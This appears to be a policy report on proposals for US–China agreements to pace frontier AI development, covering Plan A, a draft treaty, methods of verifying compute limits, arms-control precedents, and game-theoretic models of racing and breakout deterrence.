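AI Futures Project would begin with a short pause if dangerous capabilities seemed close. It would then move to either the compute shares or the nine-month rule, and later to limits on risk once competent assessors existed. It wants strict limits by the time AI fully automates coding, which it defines as the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates of when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

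The proposals differ on whether strict limits would help today. Starting early uses up time for a slowdown while AI is less capable and may pose little risk. But if a government waits for a capability milestone, AI may be well past it while experts are still arguing about whether AI has reached it. All the proposals call for trials now, such as reserving a minimum share of compute for safety, set at 5–20%.

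If China didn't follow, the United States could speed up again when it was about to lose its lead. If China did, the two countries could turn their separate rules into an agreement. Kokotajlo now prefers that the United States slow down first, although the group's longer plan starts with the international deal.

#### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a* introduces a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make a deal in 2029, declare where their chips are and pause new training while they negotiate the details. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, almost all AI chips then move to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. From the early 2030s, the two governments together raise a ceiling on AI capability, and existing companies train models up to it.

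In the scenario, the governments pause development around 2035, when AI is as good as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside secure data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them. The governments allow superintelligence only when everyone is confident that the AIs are trustworthy. This happens in 2040, but the pause would last longer if alignment were still unsolved.

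Companies would have to publish their methods for training frontier models, but not the models' weights. This would help safety researchers and let competitors catch up. Plan A is therefore much less open than Amodei's proposals to the charge of protecting the leading AI companies, and it predicts that those companies will oppose it strongly.

One commenter on the announcement wanted strict limits on sharing AI research, because someone might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such a method and kept it from everyone else, each could use it without the other finding out. Kokotajlo was open to tighter limits but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

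#### Why Plan A doesn't stop completely

The AI Futures Project also considers a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. According to its reasoning, quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, a halt is better if the agreement is likely to last and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety, while Plan A is better if the agreement is likely to collapse and more capable AI would help. The group leans towards Plan A because it expects treaties to fail eventually. It also estimates that a country hiding a small share of its chips could reach dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade.

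Plan A lets compute keep growing, so if the agreement collapsed, a very fast race could follow. To guard against this, it would have each country put new data centres where the other could seize or destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if inspections and the threat of destruction are both reliable, and if growing quickly has large benefits.

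A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years without the rest of the plan. If the agreement collapsed, fewer chips would be available for a race, but until then there would also be fewer for safety research and for everyone else.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan happens.

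### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher and colleagues think any further progress towards superintelligence is too dangerous until researchers know how to control it. Their treaty would create an executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first, and a technical body to coordinate restrictions and inspections.

The proposed treaty was meant to halt development before AI could automate AI research. AI agents now do part of that research, so a treaty signed now would start much closer to that point than one signed in November 2025. A ban on new training wouldn't remove existing models' ability to do this work, so the restrictions on research would have to cover what people do with the AI they already have.

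| Proposal | Whom it binds | Where the limit takes effect | What relaxes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | American frontier companies | Much more capable models, and thresholds that an agency would set | Better safety and security |
| AI Futures Project's American plan | American frontier companies | Around the full automation of coding | Lower risk, or China about to take the lead |
| Plan A | The US and China, then other countries | A rising ceiling, then a stop at the level of top human experts | Confidence that AI is trustworthy |
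| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A coalition open to all countries | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the current frontier | Agreement that alignment methods work |

Both international plans begin with the United States and China, but they treat other countries differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their agreement would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, impose sanctions on countries that stayed out and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries' participation in Plan A would be helpful but not strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI alone. These countries would follow the rules as observers with little real vote, in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the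 wealth.

Plan A can be less strict about this because the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. Scher and colleagues would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Either plan would therefore combine pacing between the United States and China with strategic exclusion of any country that refused to join.

### What ends the agreement

Governments are more likely to accept limits if they know how they might get out of them. Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing an agreement, for example by raising a compute cap, from conditions for ending it altogether. He found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he examined, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, defines a point at which its purpose is fulfilled and it expires. Their exit terms mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

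An end date is the easiest condition to check. But if companies expect the limits to end then, they can spend the preceding months preparing to race, and everyone with a stake will lobby over renewal. A council of experts could instead judge whether AI had become safe enough, which is closer to the agreement's purpose. However, governments might disagree with the experts about how much risk to accept, or about whether mass unemployment should count alongside extinction. The council could also work from a list of research problems, such as proving mathematically that an AI meets certain safety requirements. Companies would then have a clear target, but they might meet it without making AI safe.

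Countries would probably also insist on a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outside country obtained enough chips to match the agreement's members and started building a data centre, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

Four months' notice would give members less protection from each other, because the United States and China already have large data centres. If the follower gave notice, the leader could prepare to resume while still ahead, but if the leader gave notice, the follower would start the new race from behind and couldn't catch up in four months. China, as the follower, would therefore have more reason than the United States to want a longer notice period, or a physical obstacle to restarting, such as the data centres in Mongolia.

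Finke recommends a fixed initial period with a right of withdrawal. Members would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify the conditions for safe development. This would let countries sign before they agreed on what counts as safe. They would still need to decide in advance what happens if the organisation can't settle on conditions in time. A country that wanted to race could block agreement if the limits lapsed automatically, and a country that wanted to hold back its rival could do the same if they continued automatically.

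## Checking compliance and how long an agreement can hold

A notice period protects members only from a country that gives notice. A country could also stay in the agreement and secretly advance while the others hold back. The others have to discover such a breakout while they can still respond, so an agreement depends on what inspectors can find and how quickly.

### What inspectors could check

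#### Counting chips and finding data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking compliance into three tasks. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, stop anyone from misusing the chips there, and find existing chips that a country hasn't declared, which is the hardest of the three. Tracking looks feasible now, because so few factories make advanced chips that governments could halt production if they lost track of it. Preventing misuse also looks feasible, because inspectors could have a data centre switched off if they couldn't tell what it was doing.

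Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It looked only for the largest data centres, and the ones it found hold 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that sorts satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and a determined government might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

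How much this matters depends on the limit. A hidden site running 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty in about a month. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach it, and 100,000 chips would take more than nine months. A high limit is much easier to police, but it allows more capable models. It would also have to fall as better algorithms achieved more with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, which Chinese companies have been buying in large numbers to run AI.

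#### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a declared data centre need to know whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator records what its chips did and inspectors check the record. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it complied.

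Verifying that a data centre has not carried out a large training run can require very complete records. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the month's use. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%.

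To check training records, inspectors could rerun parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) combines such checks with others that rely on people, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several independent methods.

| Method | What it could reveal | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
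|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Feasible if chipmakers cooperate | Misses existing hidden chips |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | In use | Misses small or disguised sites |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Some features common, but not secure enough for this | A rival may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Small pilots | Strongest versions need new hardware |
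| Power meters and reruns | Whether declared work explains the compute used | Research and small pilots | Operators might fake code or data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Usable with little preparation | Depends on staff telling the truth |
| Evaluators inside companies | Training methods and unreleased models | Starting at some American companies | A rival government may not trust them |

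The hardware methods are far from ready for a treaty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which reruns computations and uses network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing devices on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including failures. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that engineers could design and test one promising device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Installing it across two countries would take longer.

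Better monitoring devices wouldn't solve the problem of hidden sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors. But the method works only on clusters that inspectors already know about.

#### Evaluators and staff

Evaluators with an employee's access can see things a power meter can't detect, such as a plan for the next model. But Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that they solve the problem of checking compliance within a company, not between rival countries. Beijing has little reason to believe an American evaluator who reports that an American company has stopped development.

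The evaluators' independence is also in doubt domestically. Aditya Sinha, in a column for The New Indian Express, contrasts them with bank examiners, who work for the banking supervisor. AI companies invite their own evaluators and can redact some of what the evaluators write. An international agreement would probably need evaluators whom both governments helped choose, and each country would then have to give people trusted by its rival access to its leading labs.

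#### Research that needs little compute

A few researchers can sometimes find a better algorithm through small experiments that satellites and power meters would be very unlikely to detect. Scher and colleagues would enforce their ban on such research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These methods might expose a large programme, but a small, loyal team could keep its work secret. As AI agents do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could report it, although it will need chips to run the agents.

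Capability can also grow without a new training run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of models that perform better when they use more compute on each problem, and therefore regards training compute as a useful measure for now but not a permanent one. Sinha adds that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks from outside like one where a model is answering users' everyday questions.

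The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, concludes that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons doesn't suit AI, which is a general-purpose technology. This is a good objection to a treaty that claims to cap AI capability directly. It is a weaker objection to a limit on very large training runs, because these still need thousands of chips that inspectors can count.

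### What arms-control inspectors could see

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem with underground tests, which couldn't always be distinguished from earthquakes on seismographs. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. It banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which others could detect from a distance.

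An AI agreement of this kind would limit large training runs and leave small-scale research unrestricted. It would slow development without stopping it, and researchers would have a strong incentive to find methods that stayed under the limit.

Better technology later let governments agree on more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, because satellites had become good enough to count missile silos, so neither country had to admit inspectors.

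Satellites couldn't reliably follow the smaller missiles that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished, because mobile launchers could move them at night. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later suggested inspecting a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. Some violations might have escaped this system, but the American and Soviet governments both thought it would catch enough.

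START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also included on-site inspections. Gan cites an American assessment, written during the negotiations, that distinguished the ability to collect information from whether cheating would matter strategically and whether there would be time to respond. An inspector who finds a secret AI training run after someone has copied the finished model has collected the information, but too late to respond before the cheating matters strategically.

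New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. An American statement at the time said that any successor must also take account of China's nuclear build-up, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026). The American and Chinese governments have agreed on little about AI that anyone could check. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that AI shouldn't launch major military strikes on its own, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that a planned system for warning each other of serious AI incidents wasn't yet operating.

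### When openness endangers security

Coe and Vaynman argue that countries rarely limit their weapons mainly because inspectors would learn too much. A visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why such limits are rare, because a country could always let the other side inspect.

In this model, one country monitors another that could arm. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, but reveal so little else that the monitoring country would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If inspections revealed only compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored country could open up as much as necessary and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. A deal fails when deterring cheating requires more openness than the monitored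 country can safely allow.

Iraq is the starkest of these cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the programmes. That office was also responsible for his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

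Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They made no such deal on land and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

AI inspectors may need to examine the very information a country wants to keep secret. Someone who checks a training run closely enough to confirm that it complies may learn how to repeat it. The same data centre might also run military or intelligence work. The leader has more technical secrets to lose, so inspections could weaken the advantage that strategic exclusion is meant to protect. China is the more closed society and may worry more about what inspectors learn about its government.

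Daley describes how these fears can reinforce each other. A country worried about spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that new technology can improve both monitoring and spying. AI could help inspectors find a forbidden training run, but it could also extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a country handed them over.

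If both countries trusted a neutral inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies, it could report whether each was complying and nothing else. Better satellites could reduce the need for access. The most promising approach may be that of the INF sensor, which checked one narrow point and revealed little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way, with records that let the inspected country verify what the other side collected and kept. Cryptographic methods can already do this for some small tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

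### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

#### The four payoffs

Perfect monitoring may be unnecessary if countries have enough to lose from being caught. Gan uses a game between a leader and a follower to calculate how much is enough. Each country either pauses or advances, and each outcome has a value:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both get 2.5 (cooperation) | Leader gets 0.6 (waiting), follower gets 3.2 (breakout) |
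| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2 (breakout), follower gets 0.6 (waiting) | Both get 1.0 (contested race) |

These values assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out successfully and gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

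Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other slows down (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get by slowing down together.

#### The least that deters cheating

Suppose that inspectors look for breakouts. Let m be the average number of discoveries a month while a country is cheating. Let w be the response window, the number of months the other country has to act before it loses its position. The chance that a breakout stays hidden throughout the window is e^(−mw).

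If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because a race at 1.0 is better for it than waiting at 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. On average, cheating is worth:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Complying is at least as good if this is no more than 2.5, which means that e^(−mw) can be at most 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

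m = ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

At the start of the pause, the leader has a 12-month window, which is how long the follower would need to catch up while the leader is halted. Monitoring then needs to make 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average.

This surprisingly small amount of monitoring gives inspectors only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time, but that is just enough to deter a government from cheating, because it would lose so much if caught. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

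#### The most both sides will pay

Each country pays 27m for monitoring. It will join only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0

Neither side will accept more monitoring than m = 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 discoveries a month. Monitoring can be both strong enough and acceptable to both sides only if 0.383/w is no greater than this. The shortest window w that allows an agreement is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

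### Why the time runs out

Because compute keeps growing during a pause, a follower that breaks out later needs less time to catch up, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Inspectors then have less time to find the breakout, so they need more monitoring to have the same chance of finding it.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
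|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window for detecting a breakout in time shrinks to 6.89 months by 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but paying for them would leave both countries worse off than racing. A fixed inspection standard could also fail without anyone noticing. For example, finding a breakout within ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

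Changes to the terms move the date a great deal. Gan's examples assume a planned pause of 36 months:

| Change | Response time needed (months) | Last month an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 6.89 | 10.9 |
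| Both countries do matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until the planned pause is nearly over. After month 31.8, a follower that broke out would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the game stops applying.

Matched safety research means that the follower does as much safety work as the leader and lets inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by 32%. In the game, the same cut lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. A country then gains less by cheating, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring. These benefits would disappear if checking the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

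Slower growth in compute would address the cause of the problem, which is a strong argument for limiting chip production during a long pause. Plan A lets compute grow and includes a five-year pause, far longer than 18.9 months, so it would depend on much cheaper monitoring or on its physical safeguards.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The main example assumes a follower that makes most of its progress by copying the leader. A follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner from the same distance behind, so an agreement with it ends earlier or never starts.

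| Rival | Response window at the start (months) | Last month an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, none from diffusion | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Six months behind, no diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never starts |
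| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never starts |

If China needed about nine months to catch up, as a 16-fold compute gap suggests, an agreement would last about eight months. If China needed only seven months, as Parrack's estimate implies, the agreement could barely begin.

When two countries have equal capability, one that cheats moves ahead immediately. If any lead is enough to win, the other country has no time to respond, and monitoring cannot deter a breakout. An agreement is possible only if the cheating country must build a substantial lead before it can use that lead.

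Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months. That is shorter than the 4.4 months a follower with the leader's compute would need, so the two could at least begin an agreement. Strategic exclusion that pushes a rival towards independent research could therefore make an agreement harder to start, as well as shortening the time a leader can pause alone.

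### What the model leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the dates are very sensitive to them. If the leader expected to win 60% of control in a contested race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only 2.9 months. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond wouldn't be credible. As safety research during the pause made a race less dangerous, an agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The order of these effects is more useful than the exact months.

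Being overtaken during the pause also counts as a serious loss in the model, although the overtaken leader in Gan's main simulation still finishes takeoff first. The response window therefore matters only if a country could gain something important from a temporary lead, such as a military advantage.

Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. In practice, they might mistake an ordinary computing job for forbidden training, and a government that believed them could restart the race even though no one had broken the agreement. Governments might also dismiss a true report as a mistake. Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the secrets it could expose. If Coe and Vaynman are right, exposing those secrets could make the cost of monitoring much higher than it looks, and in Gan's example doubling the cost is enough to prevent an agreement.

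The model is too pessimistic partly because it leaves out renegotiation. The countries can't agree on stricter inspections as the window shrinks, or make future benefits depend on good behaviour now. Regular renewals could help by allowing both. But racing remains stable even with good monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too.

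## Why states race, hold back or try to stop a rival

Inspections can help two governments keep an agreement, but both must want one first. Several recent models suggest that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only under some beliefs about how dangerous the race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would do better if neither raced. Sceptics of global pacing often say that governments won't want an agreement because they face this dilemma. If the sceptics are right, a leader can only speed up or hold its rival back.

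### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before arguing against it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. The case for racing assumes that AGI can be built soon and that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who controls AGI, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

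They score the outcomes for each country as 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2. A government that accepts this reasoning has grounds to avoid slowing its own developers and to pursue strategic exclusion by slowing its rival's.

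The scores don't show how much danger the race itself creates. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this danger for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk, and exactly one gets AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents misuse, war and loss of control.

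Suppose getting AGI first is worth 10 points and getting it second is worth 2. Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. The table lists country A's expected payoff first, for a catastrophe penalty of 1 point (low) and 3 points (high).

| | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6 and 6 in both cases | Low: 3 and 7. High: 1 and 5 |
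| A accelerates | Low: 7 and 3. High: 5 and 1 | Low: 5 and 5. High: 3 and 3 |

With the low cost, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the high cost, A gets 5 points if it accelerates alone and 6 if both countries hold back, so it would rather hold back as long as B does too. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and both countries prefer the one in which they both hold back.

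The change comes when the cost passes 2 points. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 8 points more than being second, so the gain is a quarter of 8. In general, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when

c > (0.5 − x) × (F − S)

where c is the expected cost of catastrophe, F and S are the values of being first and second, and x is the chance that a country holding back still beats one that accelerates. The cost of catastrophe doesn't have to exceed the whole cost of losing, only the part of it that a country could expect to avoid by accelerating.

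However large c is, a race remains stable once it has begun. In this model, both countries bear the full cost if either one accelerates, so the other can't reduce the danger by holding back. Restraint also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If A puts the cost at 1 and B puts it at 3, A accelerates whatever B does, and B then accelerates because its payoff is 3 instead of 1. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks in the same way, which makes agreement look easier than it is.

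In practice, governments can revisit the decision many times before AGI arrives. Suppose the cost is 1 and each country promises to hold back until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. If we ignore earnings before AGI arrives, keeping the promise is worth 6 points. A country that breaks it gets 7 if AGI arrives before the other responds, and 5 if it doesn't. Breaking the promise is therefore the better choice only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the other country responds. Restraint is more likely to last while AGI looks distant, or if each country can quickly see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues add that restraint is easier to sustain if a steady pace earns more in the meantime.

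### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one country start ahead and make the danger depend on how carefully the winner behaved. Their model has four parameters:

- The capability gap, Δ, combines the leader's advantages in compute, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
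- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the benefit of winning safely as its unit. If C is 3, catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, represents doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The larger it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a country's odds.

In this model, each country either races or pauses. A racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a pausing country that wins has no such risk. One country still gets superintelligence even if both pause, so pausing here means putting safety first for a time, a milder choice than a treaty that halts development for decades.

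When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses improves a country's odds as much as 0.15 of extra capability would. If σ is 0.1 and the two countries are equally capable, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

A country prefers to pause if C is high enough, but how high depends on what its rival does. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The thresholds are:

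C > W × q × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1, if the rival pauses

C > 0.85 × W × q × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.15 − 1, if the rival races

Together these thresholds produce four "worlds". In Preemption both countries race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would too, but would otherwise race. In Subversion, the leader is frightened enough to pause whatever happens, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

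The next table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1 and shows which values of C produce each world.

| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

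Strategic exclusion widens the gap between the countries, which moves them down the table. If both governments put C at 6, this helps. Equal countries would need to trust each other to pause, but with a large enough gap the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. If both put C at 2, widening the gap makes things worse. Equal countries could both pause if they trusted each other, but at 73% both race. At 88% the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, because sprinting raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A government that wants exclusion to calm the race needs to know how much its rival fears losing control, as well as how far behind the rival is.

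Other changes favour a pause more reliably. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the range in which two equal countries depend on trust moves from 1.6–8.9 down to 0.8–5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would lower W, and a plan to shut the loser out afterwards would raise it. Doubling σ to 0.2 moves the range to 0.8–2.2. Governments that doubt a sprint would succeed have much less reason to try one, so confident talk about winning may encourage racing.

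Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which attracted over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit the same year. But signing a declaration commits a government to little, and neither example shows how governments weigh catastrophe against victory. The model also leaves out the middle option of continuing development with more safety work. It treats each country as a single player, though a president facing an election may care more about this year's economy than about superintelligence.

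### Whether fewer competitors would be safer

Fully successful exclusion would remove a competitor from the race, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), seems to support that aim. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of getting AGI first, while safety work makes AGI less likely to be disastrous but delays it. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a greater chance of disaster.

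When the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. This could also explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure to cut safety work.

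The result is about firms, and it applies better to a merger than to the exclusion of a rival. In a merger, the remaining company gets the other's resources. Excluding Chinese labs wouldn't give their engineers and money to American labs, and the American labs would still compete with each other.

Chip controls also tend to leave a rival in the race with less compute. In this model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. So if only a few labs are serious competitors, depriving one of chips without stopping it could make it less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find other ways to reduce the risk without removing any firm. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and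 a cautious project with government backing can do the same.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models firms, but lets two of them change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how likely a race is to end in disaster per unit of time. One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives these ranges:

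- Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- From 0.5 to (1 − g)α, or 1, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on expectations. Under the pacing strategy, a leader that is level with safety research slows to the pace of that research and lets the follower catch up, and the two then advance together. The leader will do this only if it expects the follower to stop racing once it has caught up. In the paper's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep both racing.

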